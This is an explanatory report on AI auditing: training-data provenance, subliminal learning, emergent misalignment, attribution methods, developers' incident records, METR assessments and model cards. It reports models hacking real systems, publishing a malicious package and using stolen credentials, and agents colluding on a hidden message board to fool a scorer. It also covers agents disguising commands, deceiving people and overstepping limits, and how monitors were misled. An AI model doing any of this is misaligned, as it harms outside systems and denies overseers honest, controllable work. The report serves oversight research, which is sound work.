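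Reading the number sequences would not have revealed any of this. The auditor would have needed to know which model wrote them, what instructions it had, and whether it shared a base model with the student. It also helps to know what the teacher was trained on. When Tang and colleagues moved statements of a preference from the end of the teacher's training documents to the beginning, the teacher was about as biased as before but passed on much less of its bias, a difference that testing the teacher alone would not have predicted.

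Provenance therefore has to include which base model each model came from. Suppose a company abandons one version of a model because it cheats on programming tasks, but trains the successor on that version's polite answers to cooking questions. The auditor has more reason to test the successor for cheating if both versions come from the same base model than if the answers came from an unrelated model.

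### Insecure code and much wider misbehaviour

In other cases the faults in the data are visible, but their effect is unexpected. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts an experiment that Betley and colleagues reported in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on coding tasks in which the assistant wrote insecure code without being asked and without warning the user. The resulting model sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. Models rewarded for cheating have also learned to misbehave more widely, but this model was trained to imitate examples rather than through rewards.

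A security expert reading the dataset would have noticed the bad code and probably predicted that a model trained on it would write bad code, but not that it would praise Nazis.

The original experiment had two controls. In one, the assistant wrote secure code. In the other, its replies contained exactly the same insecure code as the harmful dataset, but the user had given a legitimate reason for requesting it, such as teaching a security class. Neither control produced broad misalignment in the original tests. An auditor who received only the assistant's replies could not have told the harmful dataset from the educational one.

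Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *Inoculation Prompting*. If the prompt already accounts for the insecure code, the model needs to change less to produce it. They tested this by adding the line "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts, then evaluating the model without it. The model still learned to write insecure code, but the broader misalignment almost disappeared. They also produced some misalignment by training on answers that expressed unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, in which a search for harmful content would have found nothing. Popular tastes had no such effect.

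How common the problem is depends on the questions and the model. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the original 20% rate of misaligned answers came from eight questions that the original researchers had chosen for producing interesting behaviour. The rate was 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. The effect usually appeared late in training, and they could avoid it by stopping earlier while keeping an average of 93% of what the model had learned about the coding task. An auditor would therefore want intermediate fine-tuning checkpoints as well as the dataset.

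A clean test result may also mean only that the auditor asked the wrong questions. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% helpful conversations. It gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time in a standard test, but 22% of the time when a system prompt told it to format its answers as a Python string. They trained GPT-4.1 on the educational dataset and found almost no misalignment until they framed the questions as class material, which raised the rate to 7.1%. The same framing had little effect on GPT-4o. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites another study in which fine-tuning on educational data made models somewhat more misaligned. A stated purpose evidently reduces the effect but doesn't reliably remove it.

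In another of Dubiński's experiments, a fifth of the training data was fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest was normal recipes without fish. When the user was bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with none when the user was bored on a road trip. An auditor who had read the recipes could have thought to ask about fishing, but one with only the model would have had no particular reason to.

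Reading a dataset can suggest what to test even when it doesn't show what the model has learned. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) gives AI auditors the harder task of reading a fine-tuning dataset and predicting what surprising behaviour, if any, it would cause.

### Tracing a behaviour back to its examples

An auditor who has already found a worrying behaviour can work backwards. The direct way to learn whether one example contributed is to train the model again without it, but doing this for every example in a large dataset would take millions or billions of training runs. Influence functions estimate the answer from the model that already exists. As Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, set it out, the influence of a training example z on an output q is

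influence(z, q) = g(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z)

The loss on a text measures how badly the model predicts it, and g is the gradient of that loss with respect to the weights. The Hessian H measures how sharply the average training loss curves as the weights change. If g(q) and g(z) point in similar directions, learning z probably also made q more likely. H⁻¹ gives more weight to directions in which the model can change without doing much worse on the rest of its data.

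For a toy model with two weights, let g(q) = (3, −1) and g(z) = (2, 1), and let H have 1 and 0.5 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The influence is (3 × 2) ÷ 1 + (−1 × 1) ÷ 0.5 = 4. Dividing by the number of training examples estimates how much the loss on q would rise if the model were trained without z. With 1,000 examples, the estimated rise is 0.004, so z made the output slightly more likely.

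For a model with 7 billion weights, H would have 49 billion billion entries, so researchers use approximations. Even these take a lot of compute, because they need a gradient for every example scored. Sindlinger and colleagues worked with small models trained on at most 5.6 billion tokens and scored samples of about 5 million sentences. Their experiments still took 1,730 GPU-hours, including failed runs.

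The test of the method used pairs of models, one trained with the sentences that showed a particular grammatical feature or fact and one trained without them. The researchers then checked whether those sentences had high influence scores for outputs that only the first model got right. For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten highest-scoring examples had the right feature. For words such as "himself", the best figure was 30%, while a keyword search got all ten right. The best figure for facts was 35%. The method often picked sentences that mentioned only part of a fact, such as Paris when the fact was that Paris is the capital of France. These sentences may have helped the model indirectly, but an auditor could easily mistake them for errors.

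Sindlinger and colleagues also cite a study of models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, in which documents supporting a fact were among the 500 highest-scoring only 30 to 55% of the time. Another reason for caution is that the formula assumes training has ended at a minimum of the loss, which developers of large models rarely try to reach.

The three kinds of hidden danger in this section are especially hard to trace with influence functions. An auditor who does not know a backdoor's trigger has no output to trace. Even if she knows the trigger, removing one of 250 poisoned documents might change almost nothing, because the other 249 would still teach the backdoor. With subliminal learning, she could not check a high score by reading the example, because the lists of numbers look much alike.

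Different attribution methods can also produce different results. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could choose the method that supports their preferred claim. If a developer reports that a dataset had little influence on some behaviour, an auditor should ask which other methods the developer tried.

An auditor can often narrow the search with less effort. A keyword search is a sensible start if the behaviour involves distinctive words. She can also compare neighbouring checkpoints, as Apollo Research proposes, to see which stretch of data to examine.

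### Retraining without the suspect data

Once the auditor suspects particular data, the stronger test is to retrain the model without it and see whether the behaviour goes away. The rest of the data and the settings should stay the same, and a second run should leave out an equal amount of randomly chosen data for comparison. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, checked influence scores by retraining, using about 5,700 GPU-hours. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, Dai and Zhou's team found that removing the most influential sentences hurt a model's grammar more than removing the same number at random. So influence scores can help an auditor choose what to remove, even if they are too unreliable to show on their own that the data caused the behaviour.

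Retraining is feasible when the suspect data comes from fine-tuning, because the auditor can start from the checkpoint just before it. If one of 16 fine-tuning datasets is responsible, she can find it in four rounds by leaving out half of the remaining suspects each time. This fails if the behaviour needs several datasets together, or if any one of several would produce it. She should also repeat each run with a different random seed. In Schreiber and Goldstein's study, three of the open models became misaligned with one seed but not with the other.

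If the behaviour persists after data is removed, that data may still have contributed to it. When Sindlinger and colleagues removed the sentences supporting particular facts, the models' accuracy on facts fell by less than four percentage points, partly because the models could often guess the answer from other text.

Repeating a full pretraining run could cost as much as training the original model, so an auditor would probably have to test the data on a smaller one. That might work for a simple backdoor, since 250 documents were enough to plant one even in a model with 600 million parameters. But it could be badly misleading for insecure code, because only the largest open models that Schreiber and Goldstein tested consistently became broadly misaligned after training on it.

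## Internal test results, transcripts and incident records

An auditor can trace a model's fault to its training data only after someone has noticed it. The developer's staff have usually noticed more faults than an outsider could find in a short visit, and their test scores, transcripts and incident reports record many of them. These records count as development information because an auditor can't recreate them by questioning the finished model. For example, two of the models that broke into real systems during Anthropic's hacking exercises were an internal research model and an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6.

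An auditor can use a list of the developer's tests to find what the developer left untested. In September 2026 Anthropic wrote that it had never tried a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within the permitted area. An auditor with the full list could have looked for such gaps, though this one is easier to see after the incidents.

Conflicting results are also worth following up. Claude Fable 5 took part in price-fixing in a simulated business and rationalised it, although it had earlier described the practice as unethical. An auditor who saw only its answers about ethics would have judged the model too favourably. With both results, she would know to test how it behaves when it has tools and a target to meet.

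Internal records can also show how a company handled a warning. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview used low-level access to a running program to search for users' credentials. An auditor could ask who read that result, what they changed and whether they repeated the test. Internal criticism is especially useful for answering such questions. For a pilot review in 2025, METR received a draft review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report by the company's Alignment Stress-Testing Team, as well as unredacted sample data from earlier alignment tests.

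### Anthropic's search for incidents it had missed

On July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic began searching its own hacking exercises for anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet. By the next day, staff had found three incidents across six runs.

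The search relied on an AI agent and missed a set of transcripts from other runs that also had internet access. Staff came across these in August while gathering transcripts to give to METR, and found a fourth incident among them. It happened in January, about three months before the earliest of the others.

Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including transcripts from reinforcement learning environments and from many tests unrelated to hacking. It first filtered for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, which left 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%) for Claude to review. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar severity.

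The fourth incident came to light before METR had examined the transcripts. To meet METR's request, Anthropic had to work out which transcripts existed, and the July search had gone wrong at that step. An auditor should therefore ask how a company decided which records to search, as well as what it found in them.

An auditor who read a random thousand of the 141,006 runs would have had only about a 4% chance of finding one of the six affected runs. She needs to search the whole set or have the developer run her search.

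The larger scan is reassuring, but finding four known incidents is a weak test of it. A scan that caught only 60% of such incidents would still find all four 13% of the time (0.6⁴), and Anthropic already knew about these four when it widened the search. An auditor could test the scan better by adding altered copies of known incidents without telling the staff who run the scan what she changed.

### What the transcripts meant

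Anthropic's reading of the incidents also changed. In July it called them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. A misconfiguration had connected the exercises to the internet, the prompts had said there was no internet access, and in their reasoning the models often described real systems as simulated.

By September the company was most worried about Claude Mythos 5, which had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for most Python software. Fifteen real systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. Staff restarted the model from points partway through the transcript and edited the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the internet was real, the model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its behaviour did not change much, and it stopped only when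 the evidence was unambiguous.

Staff also showed fresh copies of the model the output of individual steps, without the preceding history. These copies were much more likely to recognise that a system was real. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in a way that justified carrying on, and that Anthropic itself had relied too heavily on the model's account of what it believed.

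An auditor who had only the July summary would probably have focused on whether the test environments were sealed. If she had also had the transcript and a way to run the model from partway through it, she could have found that better isolation would solve only part of the problem.

Anthropic also searched its training records for the cause. It found similar biased reasoning in transcripts from reinforcement learning, but the rate did not rise during training, which suggests the environments were not directly rewarding it. Adding more alignment training reduced the biased reasoning. The company found no single root cause, so even a developer with all its own records may be unable to explain a behaviour.

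### The outside inquiry at OpenAI

The inquiry into the Hugging Face breach was much more limited. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research describe the six days they spent at OpenAI's offices. They had seven agreed questions, mostly about events between July 7 and July 13.

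At OpenAI, as at Anthropic, outsiders' questions led the company to produce better records. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit. Afterward, the investigators raised questions about how it had put together the datasets, and the company invited them back to clarify these points and run more experiments. Their second report noted that the data was incomplete, and OpenAI invited them back again with a fuller set. They ended up with about 1,300 transcripts with the raw chain of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged.

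About 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another used an unsanctioned message board, and some 700 of them joined the attack. Most were trying to learn how the automated scorer for their hacking test worked so they could fool it. The investigators could establish this because they had the agents' reasoning and messages. Judged from the break-in alone, the agents could also have had other motives, such as stealing the answers.

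The transcripts were not completely reliable. In roughly 7% of them, an agent ran one command while appearing to run another. All the cases the investigators saw were small-scale, but an auditor should compare transcripts with logs that the model could not alter. The investigators also had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. A small part of the relevant activity was missing from their data.

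The agreed scope excluded matters from which the investigators could have learned more about the models' development. According to Greenblatt's summary of the investigation (2026), agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May. The scope excluded that earlier activity, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, and OpenAI's own investigation. According to Goyal and colleagues, the investigators also could not query the main model involved, so they could not restart it partway through a transcript as Anthropic's staff had done with Mythos 5.

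METR has since obtained broader terms for investigating Anthropic's four incidents. The initial agreement lasts eight weeks and can be extended. It covers transcripts from outside the incident period and lets employees share confidential information.

Soon after OpenAI disclosed the breach, METR urged AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst in depth, including the agents' "motives", according to the news site The Decoder. A log would give an auditor a starting point, but it would contain only misbehaviour that somebody noticed, so she would also need to check whether it understates the risk.

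Recreating an incident and running the model many times can help show how common the behaviour is. Anthropic's records contained a single run in which Mythos 5 published a malicious package. When the company simulated the exercise, the model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because the models said they thought they were in a simulation. Still, a single logged incident can come from behaviour that is common under the same conditions.

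### The same model in different settings

An incident also depends on how the model was deployed, including which tools and networks it could use, what its credentials let it access, what its instructions forbade, and whether monitors could block an action or only record it.

Customers use Anthropic's models with safeguards against hacking. The company left these off in the exercises to measure what the models could do, and each run lasted about 10 to 34 hours without adequate real-time monitoring. Anthropic also describes a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, again without these safeguards, and the model took unauthorised actions there too. An auditor who tested only the released product could have found it safe to use and learned little about the risk in either test.

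After the incidents, Anthropic checked which of its protections would have stopped the three it had studied in depth:

| Protection | Result on the three incidents |
|---|---|
| New monitors that block actions as they happen | Reliably caught the behaviour |
| Claude Fable 5's hacking classifiers | Would have blocked all three |
| Classifiers for autonomous actions in products such as Claude Code | Would have blocked two |
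| New monitors that read the chain of thought afterwards | Caught two and missed Mythos 5 |

The chain-of-thought monitor missed Mythos 5 because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. The other results are encouraging, but three known incidents are a small test, and Anthropic already knew about those incidents when it added the blocking monitors. An auditor would want to test each monitor on incidents its designers hadn't seen, and to know which settings it covers.

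A small deployment without safeguards can be as risky as a large one with them. Suppose a model attempts something harmful in one of every 100,000 tasks. In a product that handles a million tasks a day, it would make ten attempts a day, and if the product blocked 99% of them, one would succeed every ten days on average. In an internal test with 10,000 tasks a day and no blocking, attempts would succeed just as often. If the tasks were hacking exercises, attempts would probably be much more common.

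Permissions can be misleading too. OpenAI's agents could reach their message board with only the ability to install software packages, because they shared a package repository that did not isolate its users. An auditor who read that each agent ran in its own sandbox and could install packages might have seen nothing wrong unless she also knew that the sandboxes shared the repository.

### METR's Frontier Risk Report

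METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is the most extensive outside use of such records so far. It assessed the risk from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, with the raw chain of thought. Each also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how the company used and monitored AI, and how fast capabilities were improving.

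METR wanted to know whether these agents could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It divided the question into means, motive and opportunity, as a detective might. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) lists the evidence it used:

| Question | Evidence from the companies | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Means: what could the agents do? | How staff used agents internally, and access to the internal models | Six benchmarks, eight open-ended tasks and public reports of performance |
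| Motive: would they attempt harm? | Incidents the companies reported privately, and their own adversarial tests | System cards and cheating in METR's tasks |
| Opportunity: would safeguards stop them? | Model architecture, monitoring arrangements and misleading reasoning the companies had observed | Tests of the models without written reasoning, and experiments on how misleading reasoning can be |

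On means, METR found that agents could complete some software projects that would take a human expert days or weeks, if progress was easy to check. The agents were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent. Tests on public models could have supported much of this, but not the findings about models that only the companies could use.

METR judged motive by rating incidents on how far an agent had knowingly exceeded its instructions and how much it had tried to hide this. It gave little weight to tests designed to measure a model's propensity to misbehave, or to staged demonstrations of misalignment. It found that agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish hard tasks, or to appear to have finished them. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no case in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. System cards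 and METR's own tests would probably have been enough to support the first finding, but the second depended more on the private reports, because a company might not publish its worst incidents.

METR needed non-public facts most for its finding on opportunity. Information about the models' architecture showed that they could not carry out long chains of reasoning without writing the steps down, so a monitor reading the chain of thought was more likely to catch an elaborate plan. METR also relied on the companies' statements that they had not intentionally trained this reasoning to look legible. Such a statement can be true and still omit an accident like Anthropic's grading error, which affected Claude Opus 4.6, a model released before METR's assessment began.

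A METR researcher also spent several weeks inside Anthropic posing as a misbehaving model. With modest effort, the researcher disabled or fooled the company's monitors. But the monitors would have caught the attack almost immediately if they had been able to read the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR inferred that current models would find such an attack very hard, because they have to plan in writing. The later failure to catch Mythos 5 makes this slightly less reassuring, because that monitor could read the model's reasoning but was misled by it.

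METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one running against a determined effort to shut it down. According to METR, the breadth of its analysis and the depth of its access let it state this limit without the caveats its earlier assessments had needed. It expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible in the following months.

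### Two reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report

METR also reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August *Risk Report*, with much more information about one than the other. Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed the section on misalignment, which includes the company's argument about its training process. They worked only from the internal version of the report, and they call their review, published on October 20, "relatively lightweight".

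Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on the company's safeguards and alignment training, and called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that the company had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

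The second review was part of a much deeper investigation. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, examined the risk that AI could speed up research and development, including AI research. METR had the internal report and a large amount of other non-public data. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

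Anthropic said in the public version of its report that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less certain in the internal version. Its central estimate there was just below 2, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but it also considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated from numbers in the internal report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. Someone reading only the public version could not have known that the estimate was so close to 2.

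From August 12 to October 29, METR also saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and internal training metrics, and talked to researchers. It did not ask to try the unreleased models, so its evidence about them was almost entirely outside-the-box. METR used the dates when models became available to most employees to place models the company never released on the same timeline as the public ones. These extra data points made a lasting speedup in progress look more likely and a single jump less likely.

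METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covers the period after the risk report. Most of the METR staff involved judged that Anthropic was now improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The main analysis used a score that combines many benchmarks and gave a factor of 1.9, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions about task difficulty gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally well. Additional records had not settled the size of the speedup. Much of the evidence that METR found most informative is redacted from the public account.

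The records also contained a much higher figure from informal polls of Anthropic's staff, who said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. It also measures something different from the pace of research, because a researcher who can set up an experiment in an hour may still have to wait for the training run, and the experiment may not lead anywhere.

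The two reviews do not show that extensive data made METR more critical, because they dealt with different risks and the October reviewers were in some ways harsher about the quality of Anthropic's case. Someone without the additional data could also have calculated the 1.97 figure, which came from the internal report. The data helped more in judging whether the acceleration would last.

### Will the auditor adopt the developer's view?

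Internal results may also anchor an auditor on the developer's opinions. If she reads that staff tested for deception and found little, she may look less hard for it. If she reads that an incident was a configuration error, she may examine only the configuration.

Auditors can resist this to some extent. METR (2026) had non-public material when it reviewed the research-automation section of Anthropic's February *Risk Report*. Anthropic based part of its case on a survey of how staff used the model, and METR objected that the sample was too small and the answer options too coarse, among other problems. It also found that Anthropic's summary had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on other evidence, including its own tests of the model, and would probably have disagreed if it had only the company's evidence.

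An auditor will find it harder to avoid being anchored by what the company chooses to show her. METR could criticise a survey it had read about, but the investigators at OpenAI could not have learned through scepticism alone what the agents had done in training in May. With a list of all the records that exist, including those the developer doesn't plan to share, an auditor would at least know what she is missing.

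It can also help if an auditor writes down what she expects to find and runs some tests of her own before she opens the developer's results. A larger team could keep a few members away from those results until they have finished testing. These tests will repeat some of the developer's work, and a team with only six days may not have time for them. Such a team could still read the transcripts before the developer's explanation of them.

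## Model cards compared with full documentation

Few outsiders see a developer's transcripts, logs or training code. Most have to rely on a model card, the developer's published summary of a model, or a system card, which also covers the safeguards around the model. The developer chooses what to include in the card from a much larger working record of designs, code, data records, logs, test reports and decisions. An auditor with generous outside-the-box access would see this full documentation.

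### The original model card

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, proposed a record of one or two pages to accompany each released model. Researchers had found that commercial face recognition made far more errors on darker-skinned women, and customers had no way to learn this before using it. The proposal, presented at a conference in January 2019, included a card for a program that detects smiles in photographs:

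| Section | What it should contain | The smile detector's card |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Developer, date, version, type, training method, licence | A 2018 neural network, pretrained to recognise faces and fine-tuned to detect smiles |
| Intended use | Expected uses and users, and uses to avoid | Playful or assistive apps, but not judging emotions |
| Factors | Groups and conditions that might affect performance | Age and gender |
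| Metrics | Measures of performance and decision thresholds | Four error rates at a threshold of 0.5 |
| Evaluation data | Test datasets and the reasons for choosing them | Test portion of CelebA, a public set of celebrity photographs |
| Training data | The same detail, where possible | Training portion of CelebA |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each group and combination of groups | Error rates by age and gender |
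| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, possible harms, mitigations | Faces belong to public figures |
| Caveats and recommendations | Remaining concerns | No results by race or skin type, and only two genders |

The main innovation of model cards was to break results down by group. One smile detector was wrong much more often when it labelled older men as smiling than when it labelled people in other groups as smiling. A single accuracy figure would have hidden this difference.

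The training data section was weaker from the start. Mitchell and colleagues accepted that this information "may not be possible to provide", and asked for at least the basic make-up of the data. They also didn't want cards to force companies to reveal proprietary training techniques. Their second example card covers a program that scores comments for toxicity. Its training data is proprietary, and the card describes it only briefly.

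Mitchell and colleagues expected other documents to fill some of this gap, especially the datasheet, a companion proposal by Timnit Gebru and colleagues. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* describes a datasheet as a record of a dataset's characteristics and purpose and how its creators collected and processed it. Mitchell and colleagues expected it to also cover the instructions and pay of the people who labelled the data. An auditor who wants to know whether raters rewarded flattery would look in the datasheet, but the leading developers rarely publish one for their training data.

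Model cards have become much longer. General-purpose chatbots have no short list of uses to test, and their behaviour depends on filters and tools as well as the model, so developers began to publish system cards. OpenAI's 2023 card for GPT-4 had about 60 pages, Anthropic's 2025 card for Claude 4 had about 120, and some now have several hundred. Much of the added length covers tests for dangerous abilities, deception and misbehaviour by agents.

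### What cards do well

Anyone can read a model card without signing a confidentiality agreement. A hospital can look up whether the developer advises against medical use, and a researcher can repeat a published test and complain if the result differs. Reading cards in bulk is also cheap. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) used AI agents to collect and score the documentation of 50 models for less than $3 in total.

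Cards also make models easier to compare, at least when developers run the same tests in the same way. They would help more if their layouts were consistent. In the documentation of five frontier models and 100 cards from the Hugging Face website, Mamirov and colleagues found 947 different section names, including 97 for information about usage.

For an auditor, a model card is most useful as a list of public claims. If a developer has publicly stated that it filtered hazardous biology out of its training data, the auditor can ask to see the filter and its test results.

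### Why a card is weak evidence by itself

A card usually combines many facts into a few totals. Meta's card for Llama 4 puts one version's training data at about 40 trillion tokens and lists broad kinds of source, such as public posts on Facebook and Instagram, but it doesn't break the total down by language or subject. An auditor therefore can't work out how often the model was trained on any medical notes in the data, which she could do with the figures in the earlier section's example.

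The developer also chooses what to include and when. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on what they disclosed about their main model. Twelve published capability results, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results at release. Google published capability results for Gemini 2.5 but was not one of the four. Developers have less incentive to publish risks, which may help someone sue them, than good capability results, which help sell the model.

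Model cards mostly describe the finished model and leave out how the developer arrived at it. Anthropic's documentation for Claude 4 covered tests and safeguards at length, but the company earned no points in the index for describing its training stages or their purposes. The omitted work can be a large part of development. IBM estimated that its Granite 3 8B model cost $10 million, including $4 million for data processing, $2 million for hyperparameter searches and $2 million for the final pretraining run. A card that described only the final run would cover a fifth of that spending.

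Model cards also don't normally come with code to run or data to search. OpenAI published risk results for its o3 model but not the code and prompts that outsiders would need to reproduce them. No company in the index, including OpenAI, disclosed how much the test questions overlapped with the training data. An auditor with only the published o3 scores couldn't correct them for leaked questions.

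Finally, a reader can't check a card's claims using the card alone. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported low rates of deception. According to Charnock and colleagues, Apollo Research was concerned that the model might have behaved well because it recognised the tests, and the rates alone can't rule this out. Full transcripts could help to show whether this was the reason, as could tests that the model doesn't recognise.

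Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged that a model card's accuracy "relies on the integrity of the creator(s)" and recommended outside audits alongside the card.

### How much companies disclose

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang et al., 2024), an early large study of ordinary model cards rather than those of the leading companies, analysed about 32,000 cards on Hugging Face. Developers filled in the training section most consistently, though a filled-in section may contain only a dataset's name and a learning rate. They filled in the sections on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation least. The researchers also wrote detailed cards for popular models that had poor ones or none, and saw a moderate rise in downloads, so developers have some commercial reason to write a card.

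The transparency index is a better guide to the large companies. It has 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth a point. Of these, 34 are "upstream", covering the data, labour, computing power and methods that go into a model. Companies averaged 9.2 of the 34 upstream points, or 27%, compared with 46% for the model itself and 49% for its distribution and use. The gap was wider at some of the best-known companies:

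| Subject | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI | Meta | DeepSeek | IBM | Average of all 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How the company acquired data | 25% | 33% | 8% | 33% | 17% | 100% | 31% |
| Size and make-up of the data | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% | 20% | 100% | 15% |
| Computing power | 0% | 11% | 0% | 22% | 44% | 100% | 26% |
| Risks | 60% | 20% | 60% | 20% | 20% | 100% | 32% |
| Safeguards built into the model | 80% | 40% | 80% | 0% | 20% | 80% | 37% |

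Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed much more about risks and safeguards than about how they made their models. Only about half of the 13 companies described their training stages and objectives, fewer than in earlier editions. Only IBM released code that others could use to train and run its model.

IBM's perfect upstream score is evidence that a company can disclose a lot and stay in business. The score may be a poor guide to what OpenAI could safely publish, because IBM sells mainly to other businesses and its models are further from the frontier. Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their data, and that some companies regard their spending on computing power as a competitive secret.

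The average total score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. Much of the fall could come from a harder test, since 55 of the 100 indicators were new and only nine stayed the same. But some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025. Only seven companies prepared their own reports for the index in 2025, half as many as the year before.

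A company could sometimes earn a point by explaining that a contract prevented it from disclosing the information. This is fair to the company, but the auditor still doesn't have the information. The scores also measure whether a company disclosed something, not whether what it disclosed is true.

A different scoring system can produce a very different ranking. xAI got 14 points out of 100 in the index, the joint lowest score, but Mamirov and colleagues gave it 80%, among the highest. They looked at documentation for Grok 4.1, a later model than the index's Grok 3, so xAI may have improved. They also gave 45% of the weight to safety evaluation and critical risks, and used language models to judge how complete the documents were. For an auditor interested in training data, the index's separate score for that subject is more useful than either total.

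Studies from 2026 found similar gaps in cards for narrower groups of models. *ES-Trace* (2026) scored 26 cards for models that write code on 20 aspects of ethical sourcing. The mean score was 1.77 out of 5, and the cards contained no evidence for 55% of the model-aspect pairs. They scored well on acknowledging sources and licensing but contained little on six aspects, most of them social or labour-related, so an auditor is unlikely to learn much from them about the people who wrote or rated the training examples.

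*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found that safety sections often warn that a model "may generate harmful content" without describing the tests or failures behind the warning. Cards also tend to omit which other models supplied synthetic data or feedback, which an auditor needs to know if she suspects subliminal learning. A model's popularity barely predicted the depth of its documentation (R² below 0.01), so an auditor can't assume that a widely used model has a thorough card.

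### One fact at three levels of detail

A developer has choices between publishing a sentence and handing over a database. For evaluations of dangerous capabilities, Charnock and colleagues describe minimal, substantial and comprehensive disclosure to the evaluator. Their levels also cover deployment, internal tests and safeguards, but the differences are easiest to see by following one fact, the hazardous content of the training data:

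| Level | What the evaluator receives | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Excluded topics and websites, dual-use topics included, and subjects covered in fine-tuning and safety training | What should I test? |
| Substantial | Share of dual-use text, estimates of how much got past the filters, and a breakdown by language and type of data | How much is left, and where? |
| Comprehensive | Detailed composition, methods for filtering and for making synthetic data, and controlled queries of the datasets | Is the estimate right, and is a particular text in there? |

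Dual-use text is material with both legitimate and harmful uses, such as a paper on how viruses spread.

Under minimal disclosure, the developer might report only that it filtered out pages about making viruses more dangerous. The evaluator can question the model on that subject, but she doesn't know whether the filter worked. If the model answers well, the filter may have missed some pages, or the model may have worked out the answer from ordinary biology.

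At the substantial level, the developer might report that the data originally contained a million hazardous documents, 900,000 in English and 100,000 in Russian. It estimates that the filter caught 98% of the English ones and 60% of the Russian ones. The number left is

0.02 × 900,000 + 0.40 × 100,000 = 18,000 + 40,000 = 58,000

These invented figures show why the breakdown is useful. Only a tenth of the hazardous documents were in Russian, but Russian accounts for more than two thirds of those that remain. An evaluator who had planned to ask all her questions in English would now ask many of them in Russian, which she would have had no reason to do if she had seen only the overall catch rate of 94%.

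The auditor still has to trust the developer's estimate. With comprehensive disclosure, she can read the filter's criteria and search the data herself. If the filter relied on a list of technical terms, she could search for documents that describe the same techniques in plain language. Controlled querying would let her do this on the developer's computers without taking a copy of the data. She would then have to test the model to find out what it learned from those documents.

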